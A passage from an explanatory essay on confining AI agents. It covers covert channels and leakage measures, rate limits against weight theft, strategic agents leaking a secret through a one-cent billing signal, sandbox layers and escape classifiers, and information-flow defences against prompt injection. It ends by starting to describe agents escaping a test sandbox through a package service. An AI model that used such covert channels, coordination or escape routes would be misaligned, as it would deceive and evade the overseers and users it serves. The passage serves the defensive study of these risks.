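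One remedy is for the customer to work out the bill from published prices and for the owner to accept or reject it, as with a purchase order. This works only if the customer can calculate the price. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can tell only whether a bill is roughly plausible. The owner can then learn at most the number of bits each bill can carry times the number of bills. Twelve monthly bills whose cents can be chosen freely could carry about 80 bits, more than enough for a 64-bit encryption key.

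Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory between uses. Otherwise the program could keep one customer's data and give it to its owner the next time the owner ran it. An AI agent that keeps notes from one user to the next would break this rule. A program that never called another program would be safe, but Lampson considered that impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry signals. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

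### Storage and timing channels

Computer scientists usually divide covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something stored on the computer and another program checks it. In an example from *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a note on an early operating system, a program with access to secrets either fills a shared disk or leaves some space on it. A program without that access then asks for disk space and learns one bit from whether it gets any. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource, such as the processor, and another measures how long it has to wait.

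Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, calculates the speeds of two storage channels on a personal computer of the time. In one, the sender either fills the system's table of files in use or leaves room in it. Setting each bit takes about 3 milliseconds, reading it takes 12, and switching between the programs takes 6, so the channel carries about 47 bits per second. In the other, the sender puts a file into a directory or takes it out, and the receiver tries to delete the directory, which works only if it is empty. This channel takes about 1.7 seconds per bit.

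Designers can remove some channels by giving each program its own share of memory, but much of that memory may then sit idle. Where removing a channel would be too wasteful, Lampson suggests limiting its capacity. Designers can do this by blurring the clock that programs read, which slowed one computer by only 5 to 6 percent. This noise slows a timing channel but doesn't close it, because the sender can still get the message through by repeating or encoding it. Operators can also log suspicious activity, which may show that somebody used a channel but generally not what they sent, since the sender can encrypt it first.

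### Capacity and guessing

Let $X$ be the secret and $Y$ what an observer sees. The entropy $H(X)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the secret in bits, and $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the output:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad C = \max_{p(x)}\,[H(X) - H(X|Y)]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the secret is $x$. The capacity $C$ is the largest average reduction in uncertainty that one use of the channel can bring under any choice of $p(x)$.

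*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) uses two programs to show that an average leak can be misleading. Both programs take a random 64-bit number as the secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first leaks 8.2 bits on average and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second still has to guess the other 55 bits.

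Smith therefore measures how much the output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret at the first try. That chance, the vulnerability $V$, is

$$V(X) = \max_x p(x), \qquad V(X|Y) = \sum_y \max_x p(x)\,p(y|x)$$

before and after seeing the output, where $p(y|x)$ is the probability of output $y$ if the secret is $x$. The min-entropy leakage is

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(X|Y)}{V(X)}$$

Each bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess. By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9, which matches the danger much better.

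Neither measure can exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. If there are $N$ outputs, then because $p(y|x)$ is never more than 1,

$$V(X|Y) \le \sum_y \max_x p(x) = N\,V(X), \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \le \log_2 N$$

An observer who hasn't seen the output could guess at random which of its $N$ possible values it took and be right one time in $N$. Seeing the output therefore can't improve the chance of guessing the secret by more than a factor of $N$, or $\log_2 N$ bits. For capacity, *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) reaches the same limit by showing that an output can't reveal more than its own entropy, which is at most $\log_2 N$.

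$N$ has to count every outcome the observer can distinguish, including differences in timing. Christiano's filter for proofs releases its one bit after exactly ten minutes. If the AI could choose the second at which the bit was released within those ten minutes, there would be 1,200 possible outcomes, and the filter could leak about 10 bits.

The amount a system can leak also depends on how long it runs. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) studies systems with a finite number of internal states and no randomness. Mestel proves that the most they can leak grows either in proportion to time or only with its logarithm, and gives a fast method for telling which. For example, if a program can reveal only the second at which it stops, it leaks at most about 16 bits in a day, and a second day adds just one more. A program that can send a bit every second leaks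 up to 86,400 bits a day. Mestel calls logarithmic growth safe and proportional growth dangerous, but a strategic sender might do a lot of harm with 16 well-chosen bits.

### Why zero leakage is rare

The strictest requirement is non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced. It means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secret at all:

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x') \quad \text{for all } x, x', y$$

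The capacity is then zero. Smith points out that useful programs often can't meet this condition. An election system keeps individual votes secret but has to publish the total, which depends on them. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules one out.

A password check usually leaks very little information. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that one guess at a random 64-bit password reveals about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits on average. The check's capacity, the most it could reveal on average, is still one bit, which it would reach if "right" and "wrong" were equally likely. Capacity is therefore a conservative measure and may greatly overstate an ordinary leak.

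An AI that summarises a confidential file can't satisfy non-interference either, since a summary that didn't depend on the file would be useless. Operators can still require non-interference for outputs that have no reason to depend on the file, such as the bill.

### Ten answers and a short report

Ten yes-or-no answers allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations and therefore carry at most 10 bits. If the AI may also decline to answer, there are three choices each time, and the limit rises to almost 16 bits.

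A written report has far more room. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token report carries up to

$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

This is enough to hold more than a hundred 64-bit encryption keys. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish that any reader would notice. But even if only ten tokens would read naturally at each point, the report could carry about 1,660 bits, or 25 keys.

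Limits measured in bits don't separate the leak from the useful content. Most of the information in an honest report is what the reader asked for, and counting bits can't show whether a particular choice of words also carries a hidden message.

### The Orange Book's limits

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted a security standard for computers that handle classified information. It became known as the Orange Book, one of a series called *The Rainbow Books*. It doesn't demand that covert channels disappear, because making them slower often makes the computer slower for everyone. Instead, it suggests these limits:

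| Speed of the covert channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system to count as secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | Operators should be able to log its use where possible |

These figures are a historical counterpart to the permitted leak rate of a reactor containment. The highest was based on the speed of computer terminals at the time, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal normally displayed text.

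In a guide to applying the standard, published by the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor finds no specific justification for the two lower limits and argues that the right limit depends on what the computer holds. In one example, a computer that processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. That is a hundred times the speed the Orange Book calls high, but each image would take about 200 seconds to leak, so a spy would get less than 0.2 percent of the collection in an hour. Gligor considers this threat negligible, partly because anyone who used the channel for that long would probably show up in the logs.

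In the other example, the computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in less than 11 minutes, leaving the spy most of the eight hours to use it. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before all of it has leaked. The acceptable speeds in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

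### Copying out a model

A model's weights are even bulkier than the satellite images. A trillion weights of 8 bits each make 8 trillion bits, which take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy at one megabit (a million bits) per second. The same connection could send out a key almost instantly:

| What leaks | Bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 100 bits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
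|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 64 | 11 minutes | 0.6 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| A 500-token report | Up to 8,300 | 23 hours | 83 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| A satellite image | 2.1 million | 8 months | 6 hours | 2 seconds |
| A trillion-weight model | 8 trillion | 2.5 million years | 2,500 years | 93 days |

A rate limit works well for weights because a thief needs nearly all of them. Half a model probably isn't useful, unlike a stolen satellite image, which is useful by itself. The defenders therefore have most of the 93 days to notice the theft and stop it. Hiding the weights in ordinary reports would also be slow, taking about 960 million reports of 500 tokens each even if every token carried stolen data.

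A thief could halve the copying time to about 46 days by rounding each weight to 4 bits, with some loss of quality in the model. Ten connections of one megabit per second would cut the original time to about 9 days, so the limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic together. A network limit also would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk or training an imitation on the model's published answers.

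Anthropic has introduced limits of this kind. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter security that came with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 was such a model, but couldn't rule it out. It wanted to protect the model's weights because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards.

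Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, and its security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. It calls these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other security measures, most of which are standard practice elsewhere. It expects the limits eventually to be so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before somebody noticed. In 2025 this was still a goal, and Anthropic gave no figure for the rates it allowed.

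Anthropic reports that setting the limits has already had a side benefit, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. It says it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and it regards the limits as a step toward that.

Other measures control who can reach the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 measures mainly against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and insiders without access to the weights. It did not claim that they would stop governments that target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

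A rate limit also does little to protect small secrets such as encryption keys. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup, needs only the key to read them. A key is usually no more than a few hundred bits long, so it could be leaked under any limit that would still let the company do business.

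## Why a few bits can do great harm

A leaked encryption key can do as much damage as a leaked AI model, despite being far smaller. Bits measure how much somebody can learn from an output, but the damage also depends on which facts they learn and what they can do with them. With radioactive gas, a larger release generally does more harm. This difference is used to argue that AI output is richer and easier to steer than anything in a pipe, so limits suited to gas won't work for it. Some of the claims in that argument are much stronger than others.

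### Compared with escaping gas

An AI can select what it sends, and if it knows its readers, it could send each of them the sentence most likely to have the effect it wants. At Three Mile Island, far more xenon escaped than iodine because of their different chemistry, and the mixture would have been the same whoever lived downwind. The AI's ability to select is the most important claim, because the others would matter much less if the output were random.

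People can also copy information. Gas thins out as it spreads, and xenon decays within weeks, but a stolen key still works after a million people have copied it. But Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) show in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that processing an output cannot make it reveal more about the secret behind it. Copying a one-bit answer a million times therefore increases the number of people who can do harm, but each of them still learns only one bit from it.

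Radiation does damage with its own energy, whereas a message works only through the people or machines that act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured this kind of effect in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI talked with some of them for about seven minutes, trying to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. These participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The effect came mainly from getting people who already sympathised with the cause to act on their views. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and the experimenters paid people to take part.

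The remaining claim is that harm need not grow with quantity. US regulators assume that cancer risk from radiation is proportional to dose, and the American Institute of Physics reports that they plan to keep that assumption. For messages, the evidence is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation changed people's opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message did. This suggests that more output has more effect, although a conversation also lets the AI respond to objections. But when Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, the one that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

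None of these experiments shows that a few bits are enough to do great harm, since even a 200-word message can carry thousands of bits. The best argument that a few bits are enough concerns secrets.

### The strategic confinement problem

Schroeder de Witt starts from Lampson's example of a program that hides a customer's data in the amount it bills, but treats the program and its owner as strategic agents. They can reason about what to send and how to interpret it, and they know many of the same things about the world.

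Shared knowledge lets two agents agree without communicating. If two people have to name the same number from 1 to 100 and can't talk to each other, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point or focal point. In the same way, the program and its owner could settle on which fact about the customer to pass on. The bill then has to carry only the answer and not the choice of fact, so a single bit may be enough.

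Schroeder de Witt doesn't dispute the limit on bits, which holds whether or not the sender is strategic. But a small leak can still do great harm, because a strategic sender can use the whole capacity to send the most damaging fact. Expecting little harm would be reasonable if the program leaked fragments of the customer's record at random.

Parts of this idea are old. Schroeder de Witt traces the power of small signals to 1974 work by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which a mediator's short private messages select one of many possible joint plans. Researchers who measure leaks also know that some secrets matter more than others. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), for example, uses a "gain function" to describe what an attacker wants. In such work the analyst decides in advance what the attacker values, whereas in the strategic confinement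 problem the agents themselves choose the fact that will have the greatest effect.

### One bit on a bill

Loan default is one of Schroeder de Witt's examples of a fact that a single bit can reveal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small company gives its confidential accounts to an AI service that belongs to its bank, and another AI agent at the bank reads the service's bills. The company allows only two amounts, $50.00 and $50.01, so each bill carries at most one bit. One in ten of the bank's customers is likely to default on its loan. The service identifies them from their accounts and charges them the extra cent.

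Cancelling a likely defaulter's loan saves the bank $50,000 on average, and cancelling a sound customer's loan costs it $10,000 in lost profit. If the bank can't tell them apart, its average gain in dollars from cancelling a loan is

$$0.1 \times 50{,}000 - 0.9 \times 10{,}000 = -4{,}000$$

so it leaves all the loans in place. Once it understands the extra cent, it cancels only the likely defaulters' loans and gains an average of $5,000 per customer. Some of the customers who lose their loans may go bankrupt.

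A faulty program might instead leak a random bit, such as whether an invoice number is odd. The bank would then learn a full bit about each customer and gain nothing. The harmful message is actually the smaller leak, because the bank could already guess that most customers were sound. Its entropy is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The harm one bit can do is still limited, because each leaked bit at most doubles the attacker's chance of guessing a secret. Issa and colleagues prove that this holds even if the attacker decides which secret to guess after seeing the output. The same limit applies to the attacker's average gain, provided no outcome counts as a loss. So if the attacker simply wants to do harm, one bit can at most double the average harm the attacker could have done with no message.

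The bank's gain rose from nothing to $5,000, which is more than a doubling, but the limit doesn't apply directly because cancelling a sound loan counts as a loss. The example suggests that one bit is most dangerous when the receiver can already do great damage and holds back only because it doesn't know whom to target. The limit also doubles with each leaked bit, so ten bits can multiply the average harm by up to 1,024.

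### When a limit on bits also limits harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge that would make a damaging fact the obvious one to send.
- The channel's capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact they could send.

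It is hard to establish that an AI agent isn't strategic, because developers train it and can't fully specify what it will do. Schroeder de Witt contrasts this with an ordinary program, which has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other part of the record. This slightly overstates the difference, since Lampson worried that the program's owner might have written it to leak. A dishonest programmer could have chosen the extra cent in advance. With an AI agent, nobody has to plan the leak, and the agent can choose which fact to leak after it has read the accounts.

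Some evidence suggests that AI agents share enough knowledge to coordinate. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 language models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player tried to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often matched or outperformed people, and models from the same family agreed more often than those in a mixed group. But the models had trouble with some questions that people found easy. When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first on the list.

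The agents would also find it much easier to agree on Florida than on which fact in a company's accounts would hurt it most. They must then agree on a code. A bank with many customers could probably work out the code, because about a tenth of them would pay the extra cent, but an agent that saw only one bill could not.

Reducing the capacity looks like a more practical solution. Suppose the company randomly swaps the two amounts on one bill in eight before the bank sees it. The capacity falls to about 0.46 bits per bill, just below the entropy of the default fact. But a customer whose bill has the extra cent is still a likely defaulter with a probability of 44 percent, compared with 10 percent for customers in general, so the bank still profits from cancelling the loan:

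| What the bill reveals | Average bits learned per customer | Average gain to the bank per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 |
| A random bit of the accounts | 1 | $0 |
| Whether the customer is likely to default | 0.47 | $5,000 |
| The same, with one bill in eight swapped | 0.18 | $3,250 |

The swaps keep the bank from being certain, but it still gets 65 percent of its gain. They also help less over time. If the customer's situation stays the same for a year and the service repeats its message each month, the bank can follow the majority of the 12 bills and be wrong less than once in 500 times.

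Keeping a channel's capacity below the entropy of the damaging fact therefore does not guarantee that the harm is small. Schroeder de Witt also gives a stricter condition, that the channel carry almost no information about that fact. When the sender is strategic, meeting this condition means removing the channel, not just narrowing it.

### From a partner to an unwitting reader

The strategic confinement problem is about secrets that one agent passes to another that wants to receive them. Many worries about confined AI instead concern an AI that influences somebody who doesn't know the AI is pursuing its own aim. Schroeder de Witt's argument doesn't cover that case, because a reader who doesn't know the code sees only a bill for $50.01.

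For the argument to extend to such a reader, the reader must also be able to do something that serves the AI's aim, and the AI must predict fairly well how the reader will react. The message must make sense without a private code and be convincing enough to act on.

Economists have studied part of this problem. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, model a sender who has only $k$ possible messages and a receiver with different interests. In one version, the receiver takes a risky action only when at least a probability $T$ favours it, and otherwise does nothing. The sender wants any of the risky actions. If $S_j$ is the total probability of the $j$ most likely situations, the sender can get a risky action with probability

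$$V(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_k \ge T \\ S_{k-1}/T & \text{if } S_k < T \end{cases}$$

Suppose a bank has five equally common types of borrower, each suited to a different loan. Its credit committee approves a loan only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the loan fits, and a loan officer wants as many approvals as possible. With two possible reports (one bit), the officer can get 25 percent of applications approved by recommending loan A for every borrower it suits and for just enough others that the recommendation is right 80 percent of the time. With three reports the officer can get 50 percent approved, and with four (two bits), 100 percent.

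The first few messages can increase the sender's payoff by the largest proportion. Aybas and Turkel prove that going from $k$ messages to $k+1$ increases the payoff by at most a fraction $2/(k-1)$. A third message can triple the payoff, but an eleventh can add no more than about 22 percent.

This supports the idea that a few bits can influence someone with different interests. But the model assumes that the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages, and that the receiver knows the rule and draws the right conclusions from it. Such a receiver can't lose on average, because it could always ignore the messages. An unwitting reader doesn't know the rule and could lose a great deal by trusting the AI too much, though they would lose nothing by ignoring it.

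There is also little experimental evidence about readers who don't know an AI is trying to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports on a study in which AI swayed voters' political views, but the participants knew it would try to.

In an example from *If Anyone Builds It*, Alice builds technology that she doesn't understand. She is closer to an unwitting reader than to a partner, but she needs long, detailed instructions, so her case shows the danger of a wide channel. With one bit a day, the AI couldn't explain to her how to build anything complicated, though it could still influence her choice between two plans she already had.

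### Harm that needs many bits, and receivers who can't use the signal

Schroeder de Witt accepts that capacity still limits harms that require a lot of information, such as the theft of a model's weights. Encryption keys are small but hard to guess. Under the limit that Issa and colleagues prove, one leaked bit can at most double the chance of guessing a random 64-bit key, from one in 18 quintillion to one in 9 quintillion.

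Similar reasoning applies to influence over many separate decisions. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) proves that the channel's capacity limits how much a persuader can gain. When the same problem comes up many times independently, the persuader can get very close to that limit. An AI with a narrow channel might therefore sway one important decision but not thousands of unrelated ones.

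A signal is also useless to a receiver who can't understand it or act on it, whereas gas harms whoever breathes it. If the company's bills went to an accountant with no power over loans, the extra cent would do nothing. This objection is strong when the operators control who sees the output, but weaker when they publish it or keep it for years, because somebody who knows the code may see it later. Operators also have to know what the receiver can do, which may be uncertain if the receiver is another AI agent.

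### Better AI on both sides

Schroeder de Witt argues that more capable AI doesn't help agents and overseers equally, even if the overseer's AI is as capable as the agents'. Greater capability helps the agents more directly, since the skills that make them useful also help them leak. The overseer mainly gets better at monitoring messages, testing agents and narrowing channels, and the agents can counter each of these. They can disguise their messages. They can make each other prove their identity, so that an overseer can't pose as the receiver to find out whether the sender would leak. And they can save the remaining capacity for the most damaging fact.

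The last part of this reply is convincing for narrow channels, since a better estimate of a channel's capacity doesn't show how much harm one bit can do. But Schroeder de Witt doesn't measure which side gains more, and an overseer can use its abilities in other ways. For example, a more capable customer might be able to calculate the bill independently, which is Lampson's remedy, though not if the owner kept the pricing rules secret.

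The overseer may also share the agents' knowledge. If two copies of a model would both think of using an extra cent to mean "likely to default", a third copy working for the overseer might think of it too. Schroeder de Witt argues that outsiders generally can't predict such conventions, because training settles on one of many equally good ones partly by chance. An overseer with a copy of the same model wouldn't have to repeat the training, but overseers may not have copies of other companies' agents.

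The agents could prevent the overseer from reading their code by sharing a secret key. If they don't already have one, they have to agree on it through a channel with enough entropy, and a monthly bill with only two possible amounts provides very little. A tight limit on bits therefore makes it harder for agents to set up a secret code, but can't stop them from using one they already have.

Greater capability doesn't always help AI agents coordinate. Aharon and colleagues found that larger models generally coordinated better, but more reasoning didn't help. With more time to think, one model often produced a long justification and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list.

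The reply gives good reason not to rely on better monitoring alone, but it doesn't show that overseers must fall behind. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems to limit harm even when agents do communicate. The bank in the example could require a person to approve each cancellation and to give a reason based on information the bank is entitled to use. The extra cent might still reach the bank's agent, but the agent could no longer cancel a loan because of it.

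## Restricting what an AI agent can reach

Developers can restrict any AI agent, including the one at the bank, by controlling which computers, files and tools it can reach. These limits work much like a reactor's isolation valves, and in both cases some lines have to stay open for the work to continue. In 2026, agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through one of these open lines.

### Layers around an agent

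| Layer | What closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | Closed from the start | The connection to the AI model and, for some tasks, a source of software |
| List of permitted network addresses | Any attempt to reach an address that isn't on the list | The listed addresses |
| One-way data link | Permanently closed in one direction | The other direction |
| Permission that lapses | A time limit, or the end of the job | Access for the current job |
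| Automatic cut-off | Signs that the agent is leaving its permitted area | Everything the other layers allow, until then |

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation, so the connection to the model has to stay open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to allow only this connection by default, and to check this restriction before every evaluation.

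Anthropic also asks them to let the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This resembles the way inspectors pressurise a containment's bellows to look for leaks, except that the model helps run the test. The model could leave a gap unreported in order to escape through it later, so a clean result is weaker evidence of a secure sandbox than a steady pressure reading is of a sound bellows.

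A list of permitted addresses blocks every address until staff add it, much as a locked-closed valve stays shut until staff unlock it. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But a list controls only the first computer the data reach, so if a permitted server can forward requests, the agent may be able to reach addresses that nobody approved.

Permissions that expire close an opening even if nobody notices a problem. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access, which doesn't expire, to systems that hold model weights or customer data. However, a permission can expire in the middle of harmless work.

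Like an isolation valve, an automatic cut-off needs a signal to trigger it. Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect when an AI tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false. That is much longer than the one minute most containment valves have to close. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

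False alarms usually matter less for an AI than for a reactor, where they could cut off the emergency cooling water. Ending a test by mistake mostly wastes computing time, so developers can use a sensitive trigger. Mistaken shutdowns would matter more for an agent in charge of something that needs constant attention. Unlike a reactor, a model in training might also learn to avoid whatever sets off the cut-off. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid encouraging this.

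### One-way links in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have openings for data as well as for pipes and people. Office staff want readings from the plant's equipment, but a connection that carries readings out could also carry an attacker's commands in. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), which sells one-way links called data diodes, describes a nuclear plant where these links gave office staff access to monitoring data and removed all inbound access to the networks that run the equipment.

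A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. Software can't reverse the flow of data, because the receiving end has no light source. The diode works like a check valve, but it has no flap that could stick.

US plants must be able to defend themselves against cyberattacks as well as physical sabotage. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of its Regulatory Guide 5.71, recommends a layered defensive architecture and a set of security controls. The NRC issued the revised guide in February 2023. Plants may use other methods if they can justify them. Owl lists compliance with the NRC's guidance among the benefits of its links, though as a vendor it has an interest in saying so.

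Operators could put the same one-way link on an AI's enclosure. A plant uses the link to keep commands out, and the readings it sends are mostly harmless, whereas the main worry with a confined AI is what gets out. An outgoing link would block strangers' instructions, but it could still carry a harmful report. It would also stop the AI from using websites, which have to send replies. An incoming link could supply documents and software without letting anything out, but the operators would then need another opening for the results.

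### Labels and a fixed rule

Network limits don't help much with an e-mail assistant, because it has to read strangers' messages and send its own. A stranger's e-mail could use prompt injection to make the assistant forward private files. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and checking each tool call against a fixed rule about which labelled data may enter it. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the protection doesn't depend on the language model resisting the injection.

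Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and labels the values the quarantined model extracts. A malicious e-mail can change one of these values, such as an address, but not the plan. The interpreter checks the labels before each tool call and can refuse to send a private file to the altered address.

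Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. It hides data from the planning model only when seeing them would restrict what the agent may do next. One label records whether the data are trusted, and another lists the people who may read them. When the agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both were. Its set of permitted readers $S$ is

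$$S(x,y) = S(x) \cap S(y)$$

which means that only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

Two basic rules then apply to tool calls. A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it depends entirely on trusted data, and data may go to recipients $R$ only if everyone in $R$ belongs to $S$. Developers can vary these rules for each tool. For a message, they might require the decision to send it and the choice of recipient to depend only on trusted data, but allow the text to come from an untrusted source.

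### One e-mail through the rule

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her three latest e-mails and send the summary to Ben. One of the e-mails is from an attacker and contains instructions for the agent to send Ana's private files to a stranger.

The planning model reads Ana's request, which is trusted, and calls the e-mail tool. FIDES stores the e-mails under a name such as "emails 0" and gives the planning model only the name. The planning model calls the quarantined model to summarise "emails 0", and FIDES stores the summary under another name. The planning model then calls the message tool with Ben as the recipient and the stored summary as the text.

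The rule allows this call because Ana decided to send a message and chose Ben as the recipient. The attacker's e-mail may still have ruined the summary, for example by causing the quarantined model to write nothing. But it couldn't cause the files to be sent anywhere, because the quarantined model has no tools and the planning model never read the e-mail.

An ordinary agent under the same rule would read the e-mails itself. Everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, so it couldn't send Ben the summary even if all three e-mails were harmless.

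The rule about readers can also block harmless work. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read the first e-mail, Ana and Ben the second, and Ana and Cho the third, only Ana may read a summary of all three, so sending it to Ben would fail. Developers can drop this rule for requests that come entirely from trusted data, on the assumption that Ana knew what she was asking for.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the content of an e-mail. For example, Ana might ask it to add a meeting to her calendar if anyone has requested one. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. FIDES can label the answer as carrying at most one bit, and developers can decide that one untrusted bit is acceptable for a calendar entry. A stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but one bit can't carry new instructions.

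Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker controls some of the data and that the model is trustworthy. The rule about trusted data therefore does little against an agent with its own aims, since it allows anything the planning model decides after reading only trusted material. The rule about readers is more useful because it applies to the data whatever the agent's reason for sending them. But it covers only direct flows. Somebody who can see which tools the agent calls may learn a little about the secrets that influenced its choices, and in the example of the bank's bills, one bit was enough to identify likely defaulters. Costa and colleagues considered ruling out indirect flows too, as non-interference requires, but that would essentially stop an agent from sending anything to the public after it had read anything secret.

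### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed without any attacks. The last column gives the percentage of tasks whose steps can be planned without first seeing the data, which is roughly what a perfect model could complete under the rules.

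| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules | Can be planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 | 95 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 | 90 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 | 56 |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93 | 20 | 48 | 57 |
| Average of the four | 84 | 42 | 50 | 75 |

The rules cut an ordinary agent's success rate in half, and FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of the loss. The ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions without the rules, but neither agent carried out any when the rules were applied. That count excludes cases that Costa and colleagues found the benchmark had scored incorrectly, such as blocked attacks counted as successful. FIDES completed about 50 percent of its tasks whether or not it was under attack.

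Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their perfect score against attacks therefore shows only that the rules work when the labels are right, but an office doesn't have a list of future attacks to label from.

Part of the loss in usefulness should shrink as models improve. In the travel setting, GPT-4o often had trouble working with data it could refer to only by name. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, raised FIDES's score there from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are now old, so the table probably overstates the loss for agents in late 2026.

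In banking, though, FIDES was already close to its limit. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, and the rules can't distinguish a genuine request for payment from a forged one. A better model wouldn't help unless somebody relaxed the rules or had a reason to trust the file.

An agent can also complete a task without doing it well. In one test, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the transaction's amount but not its description, which was hidden because it was untrusted. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

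CaMeL may reduce usefulness less. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Researchers were still extending it in autumn 2026. CaMeLoT adds a form of logic for checking a plan before it runs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the approach to groups of agents.

### The way out through a package service

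OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet access in the summer of 2026. Agents often need standard software packages to do their work, so OpenAI let them install packages through Artifactory, a service on its internal network (OpenAI, 2026). Artifactory had internet access because it had to download the packages.

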